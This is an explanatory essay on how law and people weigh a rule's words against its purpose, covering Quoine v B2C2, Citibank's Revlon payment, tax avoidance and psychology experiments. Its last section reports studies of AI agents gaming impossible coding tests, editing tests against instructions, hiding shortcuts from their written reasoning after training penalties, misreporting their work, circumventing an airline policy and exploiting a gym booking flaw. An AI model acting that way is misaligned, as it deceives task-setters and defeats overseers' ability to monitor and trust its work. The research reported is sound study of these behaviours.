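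The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. The appeal judges also considered his state of mind up to the trade, because a programmer may learn later that something has gone wrong and leave the program running to profit from it.

Boonen passed this test. The trial judge accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program working and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew the order book might become empty, but he had not thought in any detail about who might then buy at 10 bitcoin. The judge called the design opportunistic but not "sinister", though he found this aspect of the case the "most troubling".

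Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the Singapore court, dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to accept every result of an obvious breakdown. He proposed that a court should be able to cancel a trade if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, provided that cancelling it would not harm innocent third parties. He noted that judges already use objective standards elsewhere, including in *Ivey* for dishonesty.

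The majority and Lord Mance disagreed about an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6:15 on the morning after the trades, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance considered it the best evidence in the case, because it showed that B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a human saw the result. The majority replied that the email came too late to show what Boonen knew when the programs made the trades. They added that his surprise, if anything, helped him, because someone who had planned to exploit such an error would have expected trades like these.

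Both readings are reasonable, because the judges used the email to answer different questions. The majority asked whether B2C2 had done anything wrong before the trades, and Lord Mance asked whether it could fairly keep the bitcoin afterwards. Lord Mance's question seems closer to what a civil court is for, but the majority had a good reason for asking theirs. The parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and traders can't safely spend their profits if they may have to return any that look too good. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

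### Four programmers

Suppose four programmers each write a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, and the same breakdown brings each of them the same windfall.

| What the programmer had in mind | Under the majority's test of knowledge | Under Lord Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to keep the program running and never expected a sale | Passes | Returns the money |
| Hoped for a windfall in a market panic and knew an error could also cause one | Probably passes | Returns the money |
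| Set the price to catch customers whom a broken exchange would force to buy | Fails | Returns the money |
| Had no such plan, but noticed the breakdown and left the program running | Fails | Returns the money |

Lord Mance's test gives the same answer in every row because it depends on the trade, not the programmer. It is easy to apply when a price is wrong by a factor of 250. It would be much harder at two or three times the normal price, when a reasonable trader might suspect either an error or a panic.

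The majority's test separates the programmers by what they knew, but the second row shows a weakness. If someone could also accept the price in a genuine panic, then mistaken people aren't the only possible buyers. A programmer who fully expects to profit from other people's errors may therefore pass the test by pointing to one way the sale could have happened without a mistake. The test also rewards programmers for not thinking hard about when their fallback price will apply. The majority limited this problem by counting what a programmer should have known and by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge.

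Even the programmers who fail might keep the money because of the majority's first reason. They would have known about a mistake, but it would have been about the circumstances rather than the terms of the contract. In an English case from 2008 that the majority cited, an employee noticed that the other company had used the wrong date to calculate what it was owed. He said nothing, and the settlement still stood. The Singapore judges did not decide whether they could cancel such a contract under the more flexible rules of equity, which allow courts to prevent unconscionable results.

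The Fern lender's mistake looks like one about circumstances. Its program worked as designed, but the lender wrongly assumed that the price reflected what Fern was worth. However, the trader had created the false price, whereas B2C2 had nothing to do with Quoine's passwords. The 1871 judges made an exception for a seller who is guilty of fraud or deceit, so someone who causes a mistake is in a weaker position than someone who only notices one.

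The Moonwell loss of February 2026 is more like *Quoine*. The automated traders that seized underpriced collateral had nothing to do with the faulty feed. Their owners had presumably programmed them to buy cheap collateral in general, without any particular error in mind. On the majority's reasoning, the owners could probably keep what they bought, unless they noticed the error and let their programs continue. Lord Mance would very likely have made them return it.

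*Quoine* covers only deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If a program chooses its own price when it trades, no programmer had a reason for choosing that price, so a court using the majority's method could examine only the program and the people supervising it.

### Citibank's $894 million

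Money paid by mistake is easier to recover than money lost on a bad bargain. Judge Park (2022), in *In re Citibank*, called it a "commonsense rule" that someone who pays by mistake can usually get the money back. The payer doesn't have to show that the recipient knew about the mistake or behaved badly.

The payment in that case came from Citibank, which handled a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of the lenders. According to the Second Circuit's *In re Citibank* (2022), Citibank wanted to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest on 11 August 2020. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the $894 million of principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

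To do that, an employee had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The employee filled in only "principal", and two colleagues who checked the transaction also thought that was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but didn't give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the employee who saw it clicked "yes". The software then sent the lenders $894 million of Citibank's own money.

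Like many of the smart contracts in the earlier cases, the software followed its instructions. Citibank noticed the mistake the next morning and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million in total, but ten investment firms, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return roughly $500 million.

They relied on an exception called discharge for value. Suppose a customer owes a shop $100, and the customer's bank accidentally sends the shop $100. The shop may keep the money if the debt was due, the shop said nothing false to get the money, and it had no notice of the bank's mistake. Without this exception, no creditor could be sure that a payment was final.

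In February 2021, the trial judge ruled for the lenders in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021). The payments matched Revlon's debt to the penny. Apparently no bank had ever made such a mistake, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect that Citibank had. He admitted he might have decided differently without an earlier New York ruling he had to follow. Citibank had reported the error within a day, and nothing suggested that the lenders had relied on the money in the meantime.

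The Second Circuit overturned this decision in September 2022, on two grounds. First, the lenders had notice of the mistake. Under New York law, someone who sees warning signs that would lead a prudent person to inquire is treated as knowing what the inquiry would have revealed. The agreement entitled the lenders to advance notice of any early repayment, and they had received none. Revlon also appeared to be deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Yet none of the ten firms had called Citibank or Revlon to ask why the loan had been repaid in full three years early.

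The lenders had no reason to ask whether the payment was a mistake, because the answer could only cost them money. The judges therefore imagined a recipient who would lose money if the payment proved to be a mistake and could avoid the loss by checking. Without that assumption, recipients could keep the exception's protection by not investigating.

The second ground was that Revlon owed the lenders the money but did not have to repay it until 2023. The exception applied only to creditors who were entitled to payment when they received it.

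### When a contract stands in the way

B2C2 and Revlon's lenders fared differently mainly because of their contracts. B2C2 kept its claim to the bitcoin even though its director recognised the error immediately. Quoine had also argued that B2C2 would be unjustly enriched, but the Singapore Court of Appeal replied that a valid contract entitled B2C2 to the proceeds. Revlon's lenders lost even though Furman believed that they had been honestly mistaken. For another three years, their contract entitled them only to interest, and even that was not due on the day they were paid.

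People who lose money through a smart contract therefore do better if they can describe the loss as a payment rather than a trade. Compound's overpayment is a good example, since most of the users who received extra tokens had given nothing more in return. If a court took the same approach, users who kept the tokens would need to show that an agreement entitled them to the larger amount. They could argue that the code was the agreement, and the dispute would then return to how a court should read the code.

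When an exploit is structured as a loan, the borrower faces an awkward choice. If the Fern trader says that a contract entitled him to the $1.6 million, the natural reply is that it was a loan he has to repay. If he says there was no loan contract, he has no obvious answer to a claim for restitution. His best argument is that the contract let him exchange collateral for cash with no duty to repay, which is close to how Subramanian read Mango's borrow button. A court would then have to decide whether the false price undermined that agreement.

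### Reading code as a contract

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts that existing law could deal with them without a new statute. It said courts should interpret a coded term by asking what it would mean to a reasonable person who knows code, much as they ask what the words of an ordinary contract would mean to a reasonable reader.

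Interpretation helps more with coding errors than with design flaws. A skilled reader who knew that Moonwell's feed was supposed to give a price in dollars could spot the missing multiplication and conclude that the term meant the dollar price, whatever figure the machine used. The same approach would not help the Fern lender much, because anyone who reads its code will see that it takes the price from one small pool, which is what it did.

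The Commission also considered rectification, in which a court corrects a contract that misstates what the parties agreed. If a company and its supplier agreed by email on a 2% late fee and a programmer then typed 20%, the court could correct the figure in the code. But the parties to a public lending contract are usually strangers who never discussed anything, so they would have to find their agreement in a user guide or other published description. Terms like The DAO's, under which the code prevailed over every description, would make that very difficult. The Commission's advice doesn't bind judges, but they may find it persuasive.

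A court can order a person to send tokens back, even though it can't edit a blockchain. In a 2018 Canadian case, a company, Copytrack, meant to send an investor tokens it had issued but instead sent ether worth about C$400,000, which the investor passed on to others. The Supreme Court of British Columbia allowed Copytrack to trace and recover the ether, without deciding whether ether counts as property.

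A victory can be worth more if the tokens still belong to the victim, who may then be able to follow them to a later holder or claim them ahead of the exploiter's other creditors. A victim who is only owed money has to wait with the other creditors. The Singapore judges found that Quoine had never intended to hold bitcoin on trust for B2C2, so B2C2 had a claim for money and not for the coins. They did not decide whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since the trades. A court order is also of little use if the exploiter ignores it, as Medjedovic did in Ontario.

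## How do people weigh the words of a rule against its purpose?

Judges who agree on the facts can still disagree about who should win. In *Quoine*, four judges upheld a trade at 250 times the market price, and a fifth would have let Quoine cancel it. They disagreed partly about legal doctrine and partly about the more basic question of whether a rule consists of its words or its purpose. Legal philosophers famously argued about this question in 1958, and psychologists have more recently tested how lawyers and non-lawyers answer it.

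### Vehicles in the park

In the Harvard Law Review, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. People might argue about whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. But an ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and Hart thought nobody needs to consider morality to see that the rule keeps it out.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same journal with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Neighbours who find it ugly cite the rule against them. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, yet Fuller thought the memorial was obviously allowed. He argued that the car seems an easy case only because readers already assume the rule is meant to keep people safe.

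The argument challenged Hart's legal positivism, the view that people can work out what the law is without first deciding what is right. That view is hard to defend if nobody can apply even a simple rule without knowing what good it serves.

Frederick Schauer, a later legal philosopher, calls a rule overinclusive when its words forbid something harmless, like the truck memorial, and underinclusive when they permit something that defeats its purpose, as in the Fern trader's case. Most exploits of smart contracts depend on underinclusive rules. Judging by purpose would therefore help the patriots but hurt the trader, whose defense depends on the words.

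### A murderer's inheritance

New York's highest court faced an underinclusive rule in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Francis Palmer's will left most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Elmer knew this, feared his grandfather would change the will, and poisoned him. The will was valid, and the state's statutes on wills had no exception for heirs who commit murder. Two of Palmer's daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting.

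Judge Robert Earl, writing for the majority, admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. He rejected that reading. He reasoned that the legislators could not have meant to reward murder and would have written an exception if they had thought of it. He also relied on a much older principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

Judge John Gray dissented. He pointed out that the legislature had listed the ways to revoke a will, and murdering the person who made it was not among them. He also argued that the criminal courts had already punished Elmer, so taking his inheritance would add a penalty that no statute authorised.

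Lawyers often cite *Riggs* against people who exploit loopholes, but only Earl's first reason, about what the rule's makers would have wanted, carries over easily to smart contracts. Earl could also say that Elmer was profiting from a wrong, because murder was already a crime and he didn't need the law of wills to show it. In most smart contract exploits, the two sides dispute whether the exploiter did anything wrong.

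### Why follow the words, and why look past them?

Supporters of following the text argue that people can read a rule in advance and plan accordingly, and that clear words limit how far judges can impose their own preferences. Schauer adds that judges who look for the best result in every case will often make more mistakes than judges who just apply the words.

To use invented numbers, suppose that following a rule's words gives a bad result in 50 cases out of 1,000, and that judges who weigh everything get 80 wrong because they misread the facts or favour one side. Following the words then takes less work and is more accurate. But this comparison assumes that cases arrive more or less at random, while exploiters look for the 50 bad cases. Someone who finds one in a lending contract can use it to take everything the contract holds, so a rule that works well on average may still do badly against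 people searching for its errors.

Some evidence suggests that clear rules restrain judges. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, in which judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Kansas capped the injured woman's damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not. Some judges had a fixed rule for choosing between the two laws and others had a flexible standard. When Kansas law was the correct choice, the share of judges who applied it was lower than expected, by 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. This was probably because judges disliked the cap, and the rule roughly halved the effect of that dislike.

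The argument from predictability is weaker. *Standard Textualism* reviews every divided US Supreme Court decision on a statute's meaning from three recent terms. It concludes that judges who follow ordinary language typically arrive at flexible standards tied to the facts of the case, because ordinary language is flexible. Such standards make it much harder for other people to plan ahead.

Fair notice can support either the literal reading of a rule or the reading that fits its purpose. Roderick Jones, an Australian, applied for Irish citizenship, which required a year of "continuous residence". In 2019 the Irish High Court consulted a dictionary and decided that "continuous" meant unbroken, so even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. That reading would have surprised most applicants. The Court of Appeal rejected it as "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

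Many people also don't learn the law by reading it. In *Law's Many Users* (University of Tartu, 2025), a book of conference abstracts, Kovacevic and Bystranowski describe their pilot study of 60 people in Britain. Participants were more likely to mistake an illegal act for a legal one if they saw little moral wrong in it. For people who guess at the law this way, a rule applied in line with common morality gives better notice than one applied according to its wording.

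### Clean shoes and muddy feet

Hart and Fuller each assumed that readers shared his intuitions. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested those intuitions in four studies, mostly with Brazilian volunteers.

In the first, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had annoyed the customers. Ninety per cent said that a quiet, toy-like dog in a purse broke the rule. Only 27% said the same of a robot dog, although participants rated it almost as annoying as a badly behaved real one. They were almost evenly split on whether a guide dog broke the rule.

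The second study gave 200 people four rules, including a homeowner's ban on wearing shoes in the house, meant to keep the floor clean. In some versions, a visitor wore brand-new shoes, which broke the rule's words but not its purpose. In others, the visitor walked in with muddy bare feet, which complied with the words but defeated the purpose.

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) ran a similar comparison in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, with 60 adults recruited online. Participants imagined a university that let any car with a handicapped licence plate use its handicapped parking spaces. They imagined either being disabled and having borrowed a friend's car without the plate, or not being disabled but having a car with one. The table shows the share who answered yes to each question.

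| Study and question | Broke the words only | Defeated the purpose only |
|---|---|---|
| Struchiner and colleagues: did the person break the rule? | 62% | 22% |
| Garcia and colleagues: was it illegal? | 83% | 23% |
| Garcia and colleagues: did it violate the law's intention? | 37% | 80% |
| Garcia and colleagues: should you get a ticket? | 57% | 33% |

The right-hand column shows the case that resembles an exploit. In both studies, most people said nobody had broken the rule, even when they could see its purpose had failed. But a third of the drivers who had complied with the wording still thought they deserved a ticket.

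Garcia and colleagues emphasise that third, and argue that the spirit of a law affects blame in addition to its letter. But more people would have ticketed the disabled driver without the plate, who had harmed nobody the rule was meant to protect, although with 60 participants the difference could be chance. The purpose mattered more in another of their studies, in which every driver had parked across a painted line. When the car stuck out towards a wall, 52% accepted that they should get a ticket, compared with 97% when it blocked another space. People seem readier to use a rule's purpose to excuse someone who broke its wording than to blame someone who followed it.

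Answers can also depend on whether people are asked about blame separately. In their fourth study, Struchiner and colleagues asked 364 people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Some of them also rated whether the person deserved moral blame. Without the blame question, harmless breaches scored 3.46 and harmful compliance scored 3.54, so the rule's wording seemed to make no difference. With it, harmless breaches rose to 4.58 and harmful compliance stayed at 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues conclude that people moralise rules unless they can express their moral views elsewhere. That fits the ratings for harmless breaches, but the rating for harmful compliance, which is the relevant one for loopholes, hardly changed.

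### Whose purpose is it?

People who appeal to a rule's purpose usually mean what its makers intended. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues) gave some of its rules evil purposes to test whether participants meant the same thing.

In one study, 127 students on a law course in Ireland rated whether various people had broken rules that had either a good or an evil purpose. One rule let only trained staff into a nuclear power plant's control room, either to keep people safe or to hide cruel research into the effects of radiation. Ratings rose by about two points out of seven when someone defeated a good purpose, but by only about a third of a point, which could be chance, when they defeated an evil one. If the students had been applying the rule-makers' intent, the two increases should have been similar.

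When people appeal to the spirit of a rule, they therefore seem to be relying largely on their own view of what is right. In six experiments with 2,473 people in total, Flanagan and colleagues found that participants moved further from the text under time pressure and closer to it when they had to stop and think.

This suggests that how harshly the public judges an exploiter depends partly on whether people approve of the exploited project. A lending service that holds ordinary people's savings has an obviously decent purpose, but the sandwich bots in the Peraire-Bueno case did not. That may have contributed to the hung jury, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

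### Why strangers and lawyers prefer the text

The Brazilian results might have been specific to Brazil. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment run in 15 countries as part of a project with 5,794 participants. One rule in the experiment, meant to prevent accidents, punished drivers if a breathalyser detected any alcohol. As Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) explains, a driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the rule's text, while one who has taken ecstasy violates only its purpose.

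People generally gave more weight to a rule's text than to its purpose, but how much more varied widely between countries. Legal experts favoured the text more strongly than laypeople did because they were more willing to set aside their moral opinion of what the driver had done.

Hannikainen et al. also tested a possible reason for this preference. They paired people who couldn't talk to each other and rewarded them for giving the same answer. Players then followed the literal meaning more closely. Two people may disagree about what a rule is for, but both can see its words, so the words are the safest guess about what the other will choose. Economists call such an answer a focal point.

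People can coordinate on a rule's purpose as well as its text. Issina-Shorman, Hannikainen and Heintz, in the University of Tartu collection, describe two follow-up experiments with 176 and 175 participants. People who had managed to agree with a literal-minded partner were more likely to read the rule literally when they played with that partner again than people whose partner had followed the purpose. When the pair moved on to a different rule, only the habit of reading literally carried over. One explanation is that two people can apply "do what the words say" in the same way to every rule, but they can't infer the next rule's purpose from having agreed on the last one's.

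### Children who do what you said

Children also exploit loopholes. A child told "no more biscuits from that tin" might take one from another tin. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that this behaviour was common, began at around five or six, and tapered off from nine or ten. Parents may miss older children's subtler attempts, which could explain part of the decline.

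A child who gets around an instruction on purpose has to know what the parent wants and notice that the words also allow something else. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues) summarises earlier work suggesting that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's and both giving in and openly disobeying would have consequences they want to avoid.

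The tactic works to some extent. Adults asked by Bridgers and colleagues to judge children's behaviour thought that using a loophole deserved less trouble than refusing, but more than doing as the parent asked. Between the ages of four and ten, children increasingly distinguished loopholes from refusals too. A loophole leaves some doubt about whether the child misunderstood, and it avoids openly challenging the parent's authority. But the parent still hasn't got what they wanted, and usually suspects that the child misunderstood on purpose. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) argues that an intentional misunderstanding looks worse when it also violates a moral norm.

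Exploiters such as Eisenberg often say that they only did what the rules allowed. A child who says this may get the benefit of the doubt, because the child may have misunderstood the rule, but exploiters can seldom plausibly claim to have misunderstood. A parent who loses a biscuit to a loophole can also close it by adding a sentence to the rule, whereas depositors in a smart contract usually discover the loophole after their money is gone.

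### How tax law writes purpose into rules

Tax authorities were dealing with well-advised people looking for loopholes long before blockchain developers were. The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held about $133,000 of shares in another company. If her company had passed the shares directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the tax code let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization", which it defined in detail. In September 1928 Gregory set up a new company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares, sold them and reported only a capital gain, which was taxed less.

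A specialist tax board ruled in her favour because it thought such a carefully drafted statute should be read literally. The Second Circuit and then the Supreme Court ruled against her. The Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, so her motive alone was not a reason to rule against her. It asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended", and decided she had not, because a reorganization meant a business rearranging itself and the new company had never had any business.

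The justices read the statute's purpose into the meaning of one word, whereas Earl came close to openly overriding the statute in *Riggs*. A court could treat "collateral" in a lending contract the same way, and hold that a token is not really security for a loan if the borrower has just manufactured its price.

American courts developed this approach into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress put into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. Taxpayers whose transactions fail the test face a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

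Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which apply across the tax code and not only to particular schemes. Britain's 2013 rule covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Courts consider, among other things, whether the taxpayer meant to exploit shortcomings in the law, which is close to a legal definition of using a loophole.

These rules make it harder to know in advance what is allowed. The US tax authority normally won't say beforehand whether the economic substance doctrine applies to a planned transaction, so a company may have to go ahead and find out later. Britain limits the problem by applying its rule only to extreme schemes and requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel before using it. Court rulings also reduce the uncertainty, though most of the burden falls on the people whose cases are decided. *Alignment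 as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how, under a system of precedent, decisions on borderline cases accumulate until they make a rule's meaning clear.

### What this predicts for rules written in code

None of the experiments above involved a smart contract, so applying them to exploits takes some guesswork. The closest match is the muddy visitor, which suggests that many people would say the Fern trader broke no rule and that a substantial minority would penalise him anyway. That minority would probably be larger in the trader's case, because he took $1.2 million and nobody in these studies lost more than a clean floor or a parking space.

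The findings about legal experts fit Eisenberg's case, in which a judge overturned the jury's verdict on wire fraud. But the judge also had a different job from the jury's, which may explain why they disagreed. Experts don't always side with the text, either. In *Kennison*, the judges considered what the bank would have agreed to rather than how its cash machine was programmed.

Blockchains exist to let strangers agree without trusting one another, so the coordination game supports "code is law" for the computers on a network, which all have to run the same code. The case is weaker for the people who use the network, because both players in the game could read the rule, but most depositors can't read a lending contract. They share the website, the user guide and the word "borrow" on a button. If strangers coordinate on shared words, the words that matter to most users are in English, and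 the code is a focal point mainly for programmers.

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* also cautions that advocates of focal points consider them only a supplement to penalties and legitimacy, which usually do more to explain why people obey the law. Unlike the players in the experiment, people deciding whether to reverse an exploit can talk to each other, as Ethereum's users did for weeks before the 2016 vote.

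If precedent works in communities as it did between partners in the experiments, a refusal to intervene should influence later cases more than a rescue does. Ethereum's history is roughly consistent with this, since the 2016 rescue did not lead to one for Parity's users two years later. But newer networks have kept intervening, and because they have fewer people to persuade, it's unclear whether they do so out of habit or because agreement is easier to reach.

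A lending service could adopt its own anti-avoidance rule, such as a ban on borrowing against a token that the borrower bought mainly to raise the price the lender uses to value it. The rule would apply to the Fern trader but not to someone who bought Fern as an investment and later needed cash. But the program can't check why anyone bought a token, so a person would have to judge the borrower's motive afterwards, and until then nobody could be sure that a large loan was final. Honest borrowers would face some of that uncertainty, much as honest taxpayers do under anti-avoidance rules in tax law.

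## What do AI systems do when they find a loophole?

Courts had to use Eisenberg's and the printer buyers' searches and messages to work out what they understood. With an AI model, researchers can set up the same loophole hundreds of times, change one line of the instructions and count how often the model uses the loophole. Most of this research is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acting as agents that can edit files and run commands.

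The results go out of date quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report from early December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The more detailed measurements come from older models, which cheated often, and these measurements give a better idea of what affects cheating.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

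Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with an expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two existing sets of coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime.

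Write S for the set of programs that meet the specification and T for the set that pass the tests. In an ordinary task, some programs belong to both. In an impossible task,

S ∩ T = ∅

so any program that passes the tests must violate the specification. The share of impossible tasks that an agent passes is its cheating rate, and an agent that always put the specification first would score 0%.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models in the study, cheated on 76% of real software repairs when one expected answer in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. In all these runs, the instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

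Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade this in capital letters. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. In one task, a test required a single error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote an error code that counts as equal to any string.

Editing the tests is plain disobedience, but tailoring the code to them is a loophole if the instructions prohibit only editing, because it obeys the prohibition and still makes the tests useless. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated on contradictory tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. The studies of shoes and parking spaces found that people judge disobedience and loopholes differently, but a single cheating rate combines the two.

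Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions, using puzzles with contradictory tests. The loosest version told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests without editing them, which is impossible, so it seems unfair to call the result cheating. A second version avoided this problem by leaving out the demand to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. When the instructions told the agent to stop at a flawed test and not to tailor code to it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

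Stricter wording helped much less on real software, where it lowered the rate from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Letting the agent immediately end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention worked better, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

People also tend to use loopholes when giving in and openly refusing would both have downsides, though this resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same. The drop suggests that GPT-5 could often tell that the task was impossible and cheated anyway when the only other outcome was failure.

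Some of the cheating could be more innocent, because a programmer who finds a test that contradicts the description may reasonably think the description is out of date. But this can't explain most of it. The instructions said whether the test or the description took priority, and no description could sensibly be read as asking for an error code that equals every string.

Technical barriers had mixed effects. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still tailor their code to the tests.

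Newer Anthropic models have done better on similar tests, though not perfectly. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the company's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each one gamed an impossible task.

| Task and instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning against gaming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
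| Coding, with a warning | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen, with a warning | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.6 gamed the screen tasks more often after a warning than without one. The difference could be chance if there were few tasks, but a developer still can't assume that forbidding a shortcut will reduce its use. The digest also mentions "rationalizing around explicit constraints on narrow semantic grounds", which is similar to how a lawyer for the Fern trader might argue.

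### Punishing the mention of a shortcut

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, because a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also applied to the written reasoning.

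Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

To see what this means, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end:

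| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts quadruple, while mentioned ones fall by only a tenth. Both figures are approximate, because Google measured signs associated with gaming rather than counting every instance. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that gaming had fallen by more than half.

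Google meant the penalty to discourage shortcuts, but a model could also avoid it by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger runs.

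If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention deceiving anyone, that doesn't prove the model was hiding its intent. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that when models misreported their own work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether the models intended to mislead or were just in the habit of writing confident summaries. Anyone judging an agent afterwards may have no closer equivalent than its reasoning to the messages that exposed the printer buyers, but training can remove the revealing parts without changing what the agent does.

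### The airline that did not allow changes

A coding agent that games its tests cheats the person who set the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, found loopholes in a company's rules and used them to help a customer.

In the τ²-Bench test, a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline. The airline's policy did not allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it let those passengers upgrade to a higher cabin, where flight changes were allowed. When a customer wanted a different flight, Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. It also found a second workaround, canceling the ticket and booking again, which it reasoned was not a modification.

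The benchmark's correct answer was a refusal, so the model was marked down. In its launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, however, Anthropic called both routes loopholes and said the behaviour appeared to come from empathy for customers in difficulty, according to extracts in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

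They disagreed because the policy did not include the reason for the ban. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $150 and an ordinary economy ticket, which allows changes, costs $220. A customer who pays the extra $70 and stays in economy has paid the normal price for a changeable ticket, so the ban has worked if its purpose is to let the airline charge for flexibility.

Suppose the agent moves the customer back to basic economy after changing the flight, and the airline refunds the $70. The upgrade then served only to get around the ban on changing basic economy tickets, and it cost the customer nothing. It resembles the company that Evelyn Gregory created for six days to avoid a tax on dividends. Some versions of the model's plan included the downgrade as an option.

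The grader compared each result with a single expected answer, so it couldn't distinguish these cases. That is a fair test of whether an agent follows a policy that forbids changes by any route, but it works poorly if the policy is meant to charge for changes and the question is whether the agent understands that. It also matters that the model was working for the airline in this test, even though its answer is easy to admire from the customer's side.

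Using the loopholes did not raise the model's score, so it was not gaming the benchmark in the usual sense. The model stopped using them when Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification. Clear instructions had much less effect on GPT-5's software repairs, perhaps because the airline agent could always refuse the customer and still do its job, whereas a coding agent that couldn't pass the tests had failed.

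An agent can also exploit a flaw in a third party's software with less excuse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that Opus 4.6 exploited a flaw in a gym's booking software in nine out of ten tests. Aikido, the security firm that ran the tests, used one version of one agent program and an invented gym. It did not turn on the model's extended reasoning, which its researchers expected would have led to more refusals.

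### Agents with orders to drain a contract

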